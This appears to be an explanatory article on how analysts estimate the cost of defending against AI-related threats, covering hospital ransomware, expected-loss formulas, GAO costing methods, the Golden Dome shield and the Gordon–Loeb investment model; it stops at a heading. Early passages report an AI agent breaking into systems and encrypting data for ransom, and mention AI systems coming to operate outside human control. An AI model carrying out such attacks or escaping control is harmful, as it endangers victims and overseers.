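# Estimating the cost of defending against AI-related threats

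## What is being estimated when someone prices a defence?

Governments, companies and researchers estimate the cost of defending against AI-related threats to decide how much protection to buy and who should pay for it. An AI-related threat is any harm that artificial intelligence creates or makes worse, such as a break-in that an AI system helps to carry out, a disease that someone designs with its help, the theft of a powerful model, or a model that acts outside human control. Some figures quoted as "the cost" of these threats measure spending on protection, while others measure the damage an attack would do or what people would give up to be safe from it.

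Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until the victim pays. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware operation called JadePuffer, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out a chain of actions by itself) broke in through a known software flaw, collected passwords, encrypted a database and left a ransom note. TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns* reported that the agent once went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. A person had still chosen the victim and set up the infrastructure, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. None of the techniques were new, but the agent reduced the skill and time the attacker needed, a gain that analysts call uplift. A similar agent could give the same uplift to someone attacking a hospital with an unpatched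 server.

The hospital's managers could estimate what this threat costs in three ways. They could add up what they spend on security staff, software and backups. That is the defence cost, which covers whatever anyone spends to prevent, detect or limit an attack. They could instead multiply the chance of an attack in a given year by the damage it would do, which gives the expected loss. Or they could ask patients, staff and taxpayers for the most they would give up to avoid the risk. This willingness to pay sets a ceiling on sensible spending, but it isn't a price, just as a lock that sells for $50 still costs $50 if its buyer would have paid $500.

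No realistic defence reduces the chance of an attack to zero. The risk that remains once a defence is in place is called residual risk, and hospitals plan for it separately. SC Media's *Why ransomware is so dangerous for healthcare* distinguishes controls that make attacks rarer or milder from continuity measures, which keep care going when those controls fail.

### Four kinds of cost

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) sorts the costs of cybercrime into four categories. Direct costs are money that goes to the criminal, such as a ransom. Response costs are the bills that follow an incident, for outside investigators, replacement equipment, lawyers and fines. Defence costs are spending on staff and equipment to prevent incidents. Indirect costs include lost income, damaged reputation and, when a hospital is attacked, deaths.

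Only the defence category counts as spending. Direct, response and indirect costs are all damage, and they count towards the expected loss once multiplied by the chance of an attack.

Response costs are hard to classify because, like defence costs, they include cash that a hospital pays to security firms. A workable test is whether the hospital pays even in a year without an attack. It pays for a backup system or an emergency team on retainer either way, so those are defence costs. The invoice for three weeks of rebuilding servers is a loss. Some items fit both categories. Surnow's *Who Pays?* breaks down what a data breach cost the credit firm Equifax. The firm bore $221.5 million of immediate expenses and paid between $575 million and $700 million to settle lawsuits, and a court ordered it to put at least $1 billion into security improvements. Those improvements resulted from the breach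 but also protect against future ones, so an analyst who enters them as both a loss and a defence cost counts at least $1 billion twice. An analyst could also count ransoms twice, because Lukosiute and colleagues list them under both direct and response costs.

The ransom can be a very small part of the total cost of an attack. Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the US health system, paid a $22 million ransom after an attack in February 2024. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs go after EMEA healthcare’s supply chain* (2026) puts the total damage, including operational and reputational losses, at about $2.87 billion, or 130 times the ransom.

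Lukosiute and colleagues leave indirect costs out of their global baseline of roughly $500 billion a year because estimates of them depend so heavily on judgment. That is reasonable for a world total, but leaving them out of an estimate for a hospital would omit the harm that most people would care about first.

### Putting deaths and dollars in one sum

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, matched ransomware attacks on US hospitals to claims records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in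 an earlier working paper, also titled *Hacked to Pieces?*, that an attack costs the average hospital about $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66% of a year's income.

To compare the deaths with the revenue, regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is the money value they place on preventing one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million in total and could expect one fewer death. The $10 million describes how people trade money against small risks, not the price of any particular person.

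Ten million dollars is now a low round figure for the value of a statistical life. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central estimate as $14.1 million in 2025 dollars. At that value, the loss from one expected death is about nine times the average hospital's lost revenue, so an estimate that counts only the hospital's financial losses can miss most of the total.

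McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died may already have been close to death, in which case the full $14.1 million per death overstates the harm. The health department also publishes a value per year of life, which would suit such cases better, but an analyst would need to know how many years of life the patients lost because of the attack, which can't be determined from the hospital data.

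Analysts derive the value of a statistical life from willingness to pay, but mostly use it to price damage. This double role is one reason people confuse willingness to pay with damage. It also lets analysts extend the same reasoning from one hospital to a whole population, as the economist Charles Jones does in his model of what a society should spend against an AI catastrophe.

### When more defence stops paying

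Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 study for the UK Ministry of Defence, define the cost of cybercrime to society as direct losses plus indirect losses plus defence costs. For a threat that may or may not strike, the same sum becomes

*burden = D + p × L*

where *D* is the yearly defence cost, *p* is the chance of an attack in a year with that defence in place, and *L* is the damage if the attack happens. Spending more raises *D* and lowers *p* or *L*. The extra spending is worthwhile only while it takes more off *p × L* than it adds to *D*.

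The table applies this to an imaginary hospital, using invented numbers. A serious attack would do $60 million of damage, including deaths. AI doubles the yearly chance of a successful attack at each level of defence, and the percentages in brackets show that chance.

| Defence package | Defence cost per year | Expected loss before AI | Burden before AI | Expected loss with AI | Burden with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
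| None | $0 | $6m (10%) | $6m | $12m (20%) | $12m |
| Basic | $1m | $3m (5%) | **$4m** | $6m (10%) | $7m |
| Strong | $3m | $1.5m (2.5%) | $4.5m | $3m (5%) | **$6m** |
| Maximum | $6m | $0.9m (1.5%) | $6.9m | $1.8m (3%) | $7.8m |

Before AI, the basic package is the best buy, because moving up to the strong package would cost $2 million more and save only $1.5 million. Once AI doubles the chance of an attack, the same upgrade saves $3 million, and the strong package becomes the best buy. The maximum package is never the best buy, because even with AI it costs $3 million more than the strong package and reduces expected loss by only $1.2 million. Comparing it with no defence instead can make it seem worthwhile, since its total cost with AI is lower ($7.8 million against $12 million).

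Suppose the people who depend on the hospital would together pay up to $15 million a year to eliminate the risk. They might pay more than the $12 million expected loss with no defence if they dislike the uncertainty as well as the damage. The defence costs $3 million, the willingness to pay is $15 million, and the expected loss is $12 million without the defence or $3 million with it. Someone could report any of these figures as "the cost of AI-enabled ransomware" and support it with a calculation.

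In the table, the expected loss under the best package is $3 million both before and after AI. The whole increase in the hospital's costs is the extra $2 million it spends on defence, so an observer who tracked only losses would conclude that AI had done no harm. Spam is a real example of a threat whose burden is mostly defence spending. Anderson and colleagues report that the network of hijacked computers behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention.

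The table holds the attacker's behaviour fixed, which real attackers have no reason to respect.

### Choices that move the figure

Two estimates of what the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 cost the NHS differ by a factor of about 16, though both could be right because they cover different things. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) put the value of lost activity at infected English hospitals at £5.9 million. It used recorded changes in hospital activity and left out recovery costs. The UK health department's estimate was £92.5 million: £19 million in lost output, £0.5 million in IT support during the attack, and £73 million in IT support to recover data and restore systems. The department assumed that the attack had disrupted 1% of all health services, including family doctors.

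Most of that gap comes from whether an estimate measures lost output or cash spending. The same choice affects defence costs, since a security measure can take up time that nobody is billed for. Anderson and colleagues count inconvenience as a defence cost, including the loss of an important email to a spam filter. Analysts can put a price on such time. The US health department's default is $20.27 for an hour of unpaid time.

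With AI-related threats, the choice between total and incremental cost probably causes the most trouble. The incremental cost is the part of a defence cost that nobody would have spent without the AI-related threat. In the table, the hospital spends $3 million in total, of which $2 million is incremental. Real data rarely allow so clean a split. Semperis, a security vendor, surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals, and 84% of the ransomware victims among them said that attackers had used AI (CBS News, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, 2026). Even if they were right, the 84% includes any attack in which AI played some part, and many of those attacks might have happened anyway. Ransomware attacks on the health sector also more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (National Law Review, *Ransomware Attacks Against the Health Care Industry Doubled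 Over the Past Year*, 2026). Working out AI's share of that rise requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

An estimate also depends on the period and the area it covers. The hospital's $3 million a year might cover a $10 million network rebuild that lasts five years, plus $1 million a year in upkeep. Leaving interest aside, its managers could accurately give the cost as $10 million, $3 million a year, or $15 million over five years. Analysts often scale a national figure up to a global one by assuming that costs are proportional to the size of the economy. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply a British figure by about 32 on this basis, which also multiplies any error in the British survey.

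The estimate also depends on whose costs are counted. McGlave and colleagues found that neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients whom an attacked hospital turned away. Much of the attacked hospital's lost revenue was therefore income for other hospitals, and largely cancels out in a national estimate. A national estimate still includes the extra deaths, for which the attacked hospital may pay little or nothing. A hospital that spends no more on defence than it expects to lose itself will therefore buy less protection than its patients would want.

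That mismatch is the usual argument for regulation, but regulation also leads to disputes about who pays. In January 2025 the US health department proposed to require annual penetration tests (staged break-ins that look for weaknesses) and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). More than 100 hospital systems and associations asked it to withdraw the proposal, and TechTarget's *Healthcare ransomware attacks surge 14% amid growing cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the final rule has slipped to July 2027. A subsidy might soften the opposition by moving the cost from hospitals to taxpayers, but the login system would cost the same.

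A price for a defence also means little without a stated residual risk. In the table, protecting the hospital costs $1 million, $3 million or $6 million, depending on whether its managers accept a 10%, 5% or 3% chance of a serious attack each year.

### The threats themselves

Most of the estimates concern four AI-related threats. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) has separate sections on three of them: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

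In a cyberattack, AI helps someone find flaws in software, break into systems or deceive the people who use them. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools for this.

In a biological attack, AI would help someone make or release a dangerous pathogen. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

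Model theft means copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Loss of control covers AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, with no human attacker needed.

Cyberattacks happen every day, so analysts have incidents to count, even though victims may report them poorly. They have no comparable record for an AI-enabled pandemic or a loss of control. The expected loss from these threats depends on tail risk, the chance of a rare event so damaging that it may account for most of the total. If a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $10 billion a year at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, but $1 billion at 1 in 10,000. A decade without a disaster would be unsurprising at either probability.

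## How do analysts put a price on a defence?

The burden formula *D + p × L* includes the defence cost *D*, which analysts have to estimate when nobody has bought the defence yet. Governments have a standard procedure for estimating the cost of ships, aircraft and computer systems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, sets it out in its *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020).

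The estimator starts with the requirement, which states what the system must do, how well, where and for how long. The estimator then divides the system into parts and sub-parts until someone could price each one. GAO calls the resulting list a work breakdown structure. For the imaginary hospital, the entries might include backup servers, an extra security analyst on the night shift and the minutes that nurses lose to a second login step. The estimator also sets ground rules, such as which year's prices to use, because a sum that mixes 2019 dollars with 2026 dollars means very little.

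### Pricing the parts

Once the design is settled, an estimator can price each part from the labour and materials that go into it. GAO calls this engineering build-up, and adding the parts together gives a bottom-up estimate. In one GAO example, an estimator prices the sheet metal around a new aircraft's engine inlet, a part that took 2,000 hours of hands-on work on an existing fighter, the F/A-18. The estimator multiplies those hours by 1.2 to allow for past variation and by 1.48 to add support staff, which gives 3,552 hours, and then applies an hourly wage. The method is slow, and small errors can add up across the parts, but a reader can see exactly what the total includes.

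Early in a project, estimators have no parts list to price, so they often work by analogy, scaling the cost of one similar system. If an engine with 12,000 pounds of thrust costs $5.2 million, an engine with 16,000 pounds should cost about $6.9 million, provided that cost rises in proportion to thrust. Assumptions about how a new system compares with an old one can change an estimate by billions of dollars. In 2004 the office buying a new US military communications satellite assumed that it would have ten times the capacity of the previous model at half the cost and weight, and estimated a total of about $6 billion. An independent Pentagon team looked at past satellites, found that engineers had cut weight or raised capacity but never both at once, and estimated $8.7 billion.

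With records from many past projects, an estimator can fit a statistical relation between cost and some measurable feature. This is parametric estimating. GAO gives a formula for the cost of setting up a computer site:

*cost = $82,800 + $26,500 × number of workstations*

The formula gives a cost of $1,142,800 for a site with 40 workstations. It is based on 11 sites with between 7 and 47 workstations, and no evidence supports it outside that range. It still gives a cost of $82,800 for a site with no workstations.

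Top-down estimates scale or divide a total without pricing each part of the defence. Lukosiute and colleagues, for example, multiplied a British figure to get a global one. Such estimates are quick to produce, but a reader can't tell from them which parts of the defence are expensive.

### Running costs and uncertainty

A life-cycle cost covers everything from research to disposal, including decades of fuel, repairs and wages. GAO notes that running costs for aircraft, ships and computer systems are typically large compared with the costs of development and purchase. Estimators can overlook running costs even when they have the numbers. In 2018 GAO reviewed a $9.8 billion plan for three US polar icebreakers and found that the Navy had examined how design and construction costs might vary, but not the costs of the other phases, which made up about three-quarters of the life-cycle cost.

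After estimating the total cost, analysts test it in two ways. In a sensitivity analysis, they change one input at a time and record how much the total changes. GAO insists that they justify the range they test for each input, rather than move every input up and down by an arbitrary percentage. In an uncertainty analysis, they vary all the inputs together. They give each input a range of likely values, and a computer draws from those ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of possible totals. This might show a manager that a $10 million budget has a 60% chance of being enough.

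None of these steps stops people who want a project from skewing its estimate. GAO describes officials who assume a new system will far outperform the old one, sometimes to fit an unrealistic budget and sometimes just to sell the programme.

### Golden Dome: one shield, many prices

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is a useful case because several teams have estimated its cost and some have published their assumptions. It has no particular connection to AI. The order called for defending the whole United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China.

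President Trump said the Golden Dome missile shield would cost about $175 billion. He also promised that it would be close to 100% effective and finished in about three years, as Harrison (2025) recounts in *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit*. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now puts the cost at $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). Harrison, a defence budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, priced six different shields over 20 years, and the most expensive costs 14 times as much as the cheapest. The table shows four of the six.

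| Estimate | Total | Period | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump, 2025 | $175bn | about 3 years | Near-complete protection from all missiles |
| Pentagon, 2026 | $185bn | to 2035 | A system whose design is mostly secret |
| Harrison, tactical | $252bn | 20 years | Defence against drones, aircraft and cruise missiles |
| Harrison, ground-based | $406bn | 20 years | Defence against long-range missiles, mainly from the ground |
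| CBO | $1.2tn | 20 years | Four layers; the one in space can engage 10 missiles at once |
| Harrison, space-based | $2.4tn | 20 years | Defence against long-range missiles, with global coverage |
| Harrison, all threats | $3.6tn | 20 years | Defence against salvos of hundreds of missiles |

The totals are not strictly comparable. Harrison counts only spending beyond what the Pentagon already plans. CBO suspects that the Pentagon's figure leaves out purchases that other parts of the defence budget will pay for.

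CBO had no design, so it had to invent one that fitted the order. David Mosher, who heads its national security work, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* that his team chose a plausible, fairly large attack from North Korea, or a modest one from Russia or China. For the space layer, that meant 10 long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time.

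The layer of space-based interceptors accounts for $743 billion of the total, and The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's reasoning. The interceptors are meant to hit a missile while its engine is still burning, which leaves three to five minutes. To get there in time, they must orbit only 300 to 500 kilometres up, where satellites can't stay over one place, so most of them are out of range at any given moment. Keeping 20 within reach (two shots for each of 10 missiles) takes 7,800 in orbit. Thin air at that height also drags them down, so each one lasts about five years.

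### What moves the price

A simple formula comes close to CBO's result for buying the space layer:

*cost = missiles × satellites per missile × (years covered ÷ satellite life) × price per satellite*

With 10 missiles, 780 satellites per missile, a 20-year period, a five-year satellite life and $22 million per satellite, the formula gives $686 billion, about 5% below CBO's estimate of $723 billion. The formula leaves out running costs and is much cruder than CBO's model, but it is good enough for a sensitivity analysis. Each row below changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

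| Change | Cost of the space layer |
|---|---|
| None | $686bn |
| Launch into orbit becomes free | at least $652bn |
| Satellites last 7 years instead of 5 | $490bn |
| Each satellite costs half as much | $343bn |
| The estimate covers 10 years instead of 20 | $343bn |
| 1,000 satellites per missile, the ratio Harrison uses | $880bn |
| 2 missiles instead of 10 | $137bn |
| 20 missiles instead of 10 | $1,373bn |

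Cheaper rockets, a common reason for thinking that a space shield has become affordable, have already delivered most of their savings. Launch prices for this kind of constellation fell by about 90% after the early 2000s, according to Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). When CBO updated its old estimates to reflect that fall, the cheapest design dropped from $264 billion to $161 billion and the most expensive from $831 billion to $542 billion, as Breaking Defense reported in *Golden Dome's need for more SBIs may moot savings from lower launch* (2025). CBO's 2026 estimate already assumes a launch price below today's, and launch makes up less than 5% of the cost of the interceptor layer.

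Those 2025 figures covered only space interceptors, so the fair comparison for the $542 billion is $743 billion, not the $1.2 trillion that news reports often use. The assumed attack had also changed. CBO's 2025 constellations could stop only one or two North Korean missiles, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026).

In the formula, halving the price of a satellite saves as much as halving the number of missiles, but the number of missiles matters more in practice because nobody knows it to within a factor of two. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* lists several "smaller" attacks that a limited shield might face: one missile launched by accident, a dozen in a strike meant to coerce, 16 from a single Russian submarine, or 20 from North Korea. Defending against these would cost between $69 billion and about $1.4 trillion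 at $69 billion per missile. Multiplying probably overstates the cost at the top of that range, since each unit gets cheaper to build as factories gain practice. Harrison's figures still follow the same pattern. He priced two shields against every type of threat, one capped at $1 trillion and the $3.6 trillion one built to stop hundreds of missiles. Space interceptors account for roughly 90% of the difference.

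The cost of a defence depends about as much on the protection demanded as on the attack. Harrison's ground-based and space-based shields protect the United States from similar threats, but the space-based one costs six times as much. Ground-based interceptors can be stationed near what they defend, so two to four per incoming missile are enough. The extra $2 trillion mainly buys coverage of the rest of the world, including allies and US forces abroad. The area covered also affects the cost of the ground layers. CBO included 35 regional sites because the order seemed to require some protection for the entire country. According to MeriTalk's *Sen King*, Mosher told senators in September 2026 that protecting fewer places, or building in phases, would cost less.

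The Pentagon's shorter period explains some of the gap between its estimate and CBO's, but ten years of CBO's space layer alone would still cost $343 billion, nearly twice the Pentagon's figure for the whole programme. Replacing 1,600 worn-out satellites a year at $22 million each would cost about $35 billion a year. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to spend an average of about $15 billion a year on the whole programme over the next few years. Unless much of the money comes from other budgets, the Pentagon can't be planning to maintain a constellation of that size.

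Guetlein does not dispute this. He argues that CBO priced a system he isn't building, and that it extrapolated from the cost of old technology. This objection to costing by analogy is fair in principle. Mosher answered, "We tend to estimate what we see", and added that some of the new technology, such as lasers in space, won't be ready soon. Better cost data would not settle the argument, because the two men are pricing different systems. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that the first stage is meant to deter a strike on the country's leaders or a limited attack by a rogue state, a much smaller job than the one in the executive order.

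The cost of some defences doesn't depend on the size of the attack in this way. In *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, CBO estimated that equipment to protect 100 sites from small drones would cost about $7.4 billion, plus $500 million a year to run. Each site needs its own equipment, so the equipment bill is $74 million multiplied by the number of sites. The price of equipment matters a good deal here, and the main decision is how many sites the government wants to protect. Hospital cybersecurity is closer to this case than to Golden Dome.

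### What is missing for AI-related threats

CBO could at least start from missiles that exist. Analysts know roughly how long their engines burn and can make an informed guess at how many North Korea has. There is no past engineered pandemic to base an estimate on, so an analyst pricing a stockpile of protective masks must first assume how the disease spreads, how many people need protection and for how many months. RAND, a US research institute, had to do this when it estimated the cost of civilian biodefence. Even for ransomware, where there are past attacks to study, those carried out by people are a weak guide to what AI agents will do.

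Prices also change quickly. Launch became 90% cheaper over about two decades, which cut CBO's old totals by more than a third. The price of running an AI model of a given ability has fallen much faster. Cheaper models help both defenders and attackers search software for flaws. A 20-year life-cycle cost at today's prices could therefore be far too high or far too low, and a statistical relation fitted to last year's incidents may already be outside the range where it holds. Attackers can also respond to the defence itself. If an attacker adds one missile, the defender has to add hundreds of satellites, an extreme case of what analysts call the cost-exchange ratio.

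Many defences against AI-related threats have never been built at full scale. Analysts need at least one finished system to estimate a cost by analogy, and several for a parametric estimate. Golden Dome has the same problem, since no country has ever deployed interceptors in orbit. An analyst can get a quote for a security guard or a respirator, but has few finished examples of a data centre that could keep out the best intelligence services, or of a city that could keep working through a pandemic much worse than Covid-19. Adding up the prices of the parts can easily leave out the work of making them function together.

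GAO would call figures built on inputs like these rough-order-of-magnitude estimates. One person can make such an estimate in a few hours or days, and it can help rule options in or out. GAO warns against using one to set a budget.

### Asking experts instead

When estimators don't have enough records, they ask experts. GAO lists expert opinion among its costing methods, and even an estimate based on a similar system relies on someone's judgement about how much harder the new one will be. Structured expert judgement, also called expert elicitation, is an attempt to collect such judgements in a disciplined way.

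The analyst first defines the quantity precisely enough that all the experts will read it the same way, for example as "the yearly wage bill, in 2026 dollars, for guarding one site of a stated size around the clock" rather than "the cost of securing a data centre". Each expert then answers alone, giving a central figure along with a low and a high one, often set so that the true value should fall between them nine times in ten. In the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, the experts next see one another's answers and reasons without names attached, and may revise their own. Finally, the analyst combines the answers. Some analysts weight every expert equally, while others use the statistician Roger Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts whose ranges were narrow and accurate on test questions with known answers. The combined ranges can then go into an uncertainty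 analysis like any other input.

The best-known weakness of expert estimates is overconfidence. When people, including experts, give ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, it falls outside them far more than 10% of the time. People also tend to stay close to any number they have already heard, so a panel that has read about a $185 billion shield will probably give different answers from one that has read about a $1.2 trillion shield. Asking more people helps only if their errors differ, and specialists in a small field have often read the same papers and worked at the same few organisations. The people who know most about a defence may also have a financial interest in the estimate because they sell it.

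Cooke's test questions help with some of this, but only if they resemble the real question. An engineer's skill at predicting next year's server prices is weak evidence that they can estimate the cost of containing an AI system more capable than any that exists. The panel may never find out whether its estimates for rare disasters were right.

Combining answers can also hide useful information about why the experts disagree. Suppose half of them think a defence would cost $1 billion and half think $100 billion. The average is $50.5 billion, which no one on the panel believes. The two groups may well agree about what guards and equipment cost but disagree about what the defence has to stop. If so, the analyst would do better to ask each group which attack it had in mind and publish a price for each attack. Harrison did something similar with his six shields and left the choice between them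 to policymakers.

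## How much defence is worth buying when the attacker adapts?

A hospital choosing among four security packages can compare them one by one, but a company that could spend any amount needs a rule for when to stop spending. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, derived such a rule for a company whose attacker does not react to its defences. Most later models extend theirs by letting the attacker react.

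### The Gordon–Loeb model

Vulnerability, *v*, is the chance that an attempted break-in succeeds if the company buys no further protection. The potential loss, *L*, is the chance that somebody makes an attempt multiplied by the damage a successful one would do, so this *L* already contains a probability, unlike the *L* in the burden formula. The company spends *z*, and the breach function *S(z, v)* gives the chance of a successful break-in that remains afterwards. The company wants to maximise

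*net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The company should therefore stop spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

To get a number, an analyst has to choose a breach function. One family that Gordon and Loeb study is

*S(z, v) = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β*

where α and β measure how well the money works. With β = 1 and α = 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, the next halving costs $200,000, and the one after that costs $400,000. The best budget is then

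*z\* = (√(vαL) − 1) ÷ α*

A company with a potential loss of $10 million and a vulnerability of 0.4 has an expected loss of $4 million and should spend about $532,000 on defence. The table changes one or two inputs at a time.

| Change | Best spending | Chance of breach that remains | Spending plus remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $532,000 | 6.3% | $1.16m |
| Vulnerability doubles to 0.8 | $794,000 | 8.9% | $1.69m |
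| α doubles | $397,000 | 4.5% | $0.84m |
| Both double | $582,000 | 6.3% | $1.21m |
| α falls to a tenth | $1,000,000 | 20% | $3.00m |
| α falls to a fiftieth | $0 | 40% | $4.00m |

AI can therefore raise or lower the right budget. If it helps attackers find a way in, *v* goes up and the company should spend more. If it makes each dollar of security spending more effective, α goes up, and this company should spend less and still end up safer. But better tools reduce the budget only once they are already fairly good, because a company has little reason to buy tools that barely work. With an expected loss of $4 million, the best budget rises to a peak of $1 million as tools improve, then falls. A security budget can therefore fall because the available defences are very effective or because they are too weak to be worth buying.

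*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) has a similar square-root rule for firms that deploy AI systems themselves. The best defence per unit of AI deployed is √(λθ) − 1, where θ is the system's capability and λ scales the loss from a breach. It is zero when λθ is 1 or less. If λθ rises from 4 to 16, defence per unit rises from 1 to 3. The square root comes from the assumed breach function in both models, so it would be unwise to expect real budgets to follow it. The threshold below which extra defence isn't worth buying is more robust, because it requires only that the first extra dollar spent on defence saves less than a dollar.

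### The 37% rule and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of breach function, the best budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss *vL*, or about 37%. For the family above with β = 1, the ceiling is 25%. According to *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023), the mathematicians Baryshnikov and Lelarge later extended the 37% rule independently. It holds whenever the breach function is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

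At the best budget, the last dollar removes one dollar of expected loss. If $1 million of expected loss remains, that dollar removed a millionth of it, so every earlier dollar must have removed at least a millionth of what remained at the time. If the best budget leaves a fraction *u* of the original expected loss, *vL*, then cutting the loss that far at the last dollar's rate or faster takes at most *u × ln(1/u) × vL* dollars. Since *u × ln(1/u)* is never greater than 1/e, the best budget is never more than 1/e of the original expected loss.

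The rule fails for threats that a company can remove completely. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs breach functions that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Without one technical condition about smoothness, the figure approaches 100%. For example, if replacing an obsolete machine costs $3.9 million and removes the whole $4 million expected loss, the company should replace it, even though this means spending 97.5% of the expected loss.

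According to Willemson, Hausken found the first counterexamples to Gordon and Loeb's rule by studying defences whose first dollars achieve less than later ones, such as a fence that is useless until it closes. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the company already has some security staff and equipment, so that new protection has no set-up cost. Their rule therefore doesn't cover a defence that needs a secure building before it protects anything.

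The most vulnerable asset isn't always the best one to protect. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of breach functions, very exposed information is extremely expensive to secure. Their example is a planned sale of a business unit that too many people already know about. For a potential loss of $400,000 and α = 0.00001, spending is worthwhile only when vulnerability lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, reaches a similar result for an imaginary appliance maker that buys security in steps of $1 million. A $100 million database with a 20% chance of a breach gets $4 million, while an equally valuable one with an 80% chance gets only $3 million, because the example assumes that money reduces the larger risk faster.

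That guide also counts losses that fall on outsiders. If a breach would cost the company's customers another $10 million, then for society *L* is $20 million and the best budget is $794,000, although the company still has reason to spend only $532,000.

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. They also treat the company as risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome, which poorly describes anyone facing ruin. The 37% rule is therefore a useful check on an office security budget, but it should not be applied to defence against an engineered pandemic.

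### Break-even analysis

Few companies know their breach function, and Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for finding *v* or the chance of an attempt. Break-even analysis needs less information. The analyst works out how likely an attack would have to be for a defence to pay for itself, and then asks whether the real chance is plausibly higher or lower than that:

*break-even chance = cost of the defence ÷ (damage × share of the risk removed)*

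For the imaginary hospital, moving from the basic to the strong package cost an extra $2 million a year and halved the chance of an attack that would cost $60 million. The upgrade breaks even if the yearly chance of an attack under the basic package is 6.7%. That chance was 5% before AI and 10% after it, so the managers only need to judge whether it is now above or below 6.7%, not forecast it precisely.

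The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied this method to American counterterrorism in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011). They estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of September 2001. They assumed that the extra spending removed 45% of the risk, and that a successful car bombing like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010 would cause about $100 million of damage. The extra spending would be justified only if, without it, at least 1,667 such attacks would succeed each year, or more than four a day. They concluded that the spending was excessive.

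The conclusion is persuasive for car bombs but less so for rare disasters, since the same $75 billion would break even against a single $5 trillion attack with a 3.3% chance of happening each year. Most people would call 3.3% too high for a nuclear attack on an American city, but they have no record of incidents to prove it. For AI-enabled pandemics, too, break-even analysis identifies the probability people disagree about but doesn't help settle the disagreement.

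### What it costs to cancel a dollar of attack

Break-even analysis assumes a fixed threat, but an opponent who sees a defence being built may buy more weapons. American officials faced this problem when President Reagan proposed a missile shield in 1983. Two years later his arms-control adviser Paul Nitze set out conditions that a shield should meet before deployment. It had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding more defence had to be cheaper than adding the missiles to overcome it. Otherwise the Soviet Union could offset each improvement for less than it had cost.

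The last of these Nitze criteria requires a cost-exchange ratio below 1, meaning that the defender must spend less than one dollar to cancel each dollar the attacker spends. Golden Dome's space layer would fail this test badly, because it would cost about $69 billion for each additional missile.

A defence can be worth buying even when the ratio is above 1. If a hospital must spend $50,000 to counter a gang's extra $10,000, the ratio is 5, but the hospital should still pay if not doing so would add $1 million to its expected losses. Nitze's test matters most when rivals have similar budgets and can each keep adding weapons. In cybersecurity, the ratio also depends on how many defenders share a cost. A software company pays for a patch once, and it protects every customer who installs it.

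### An attacker who can try again

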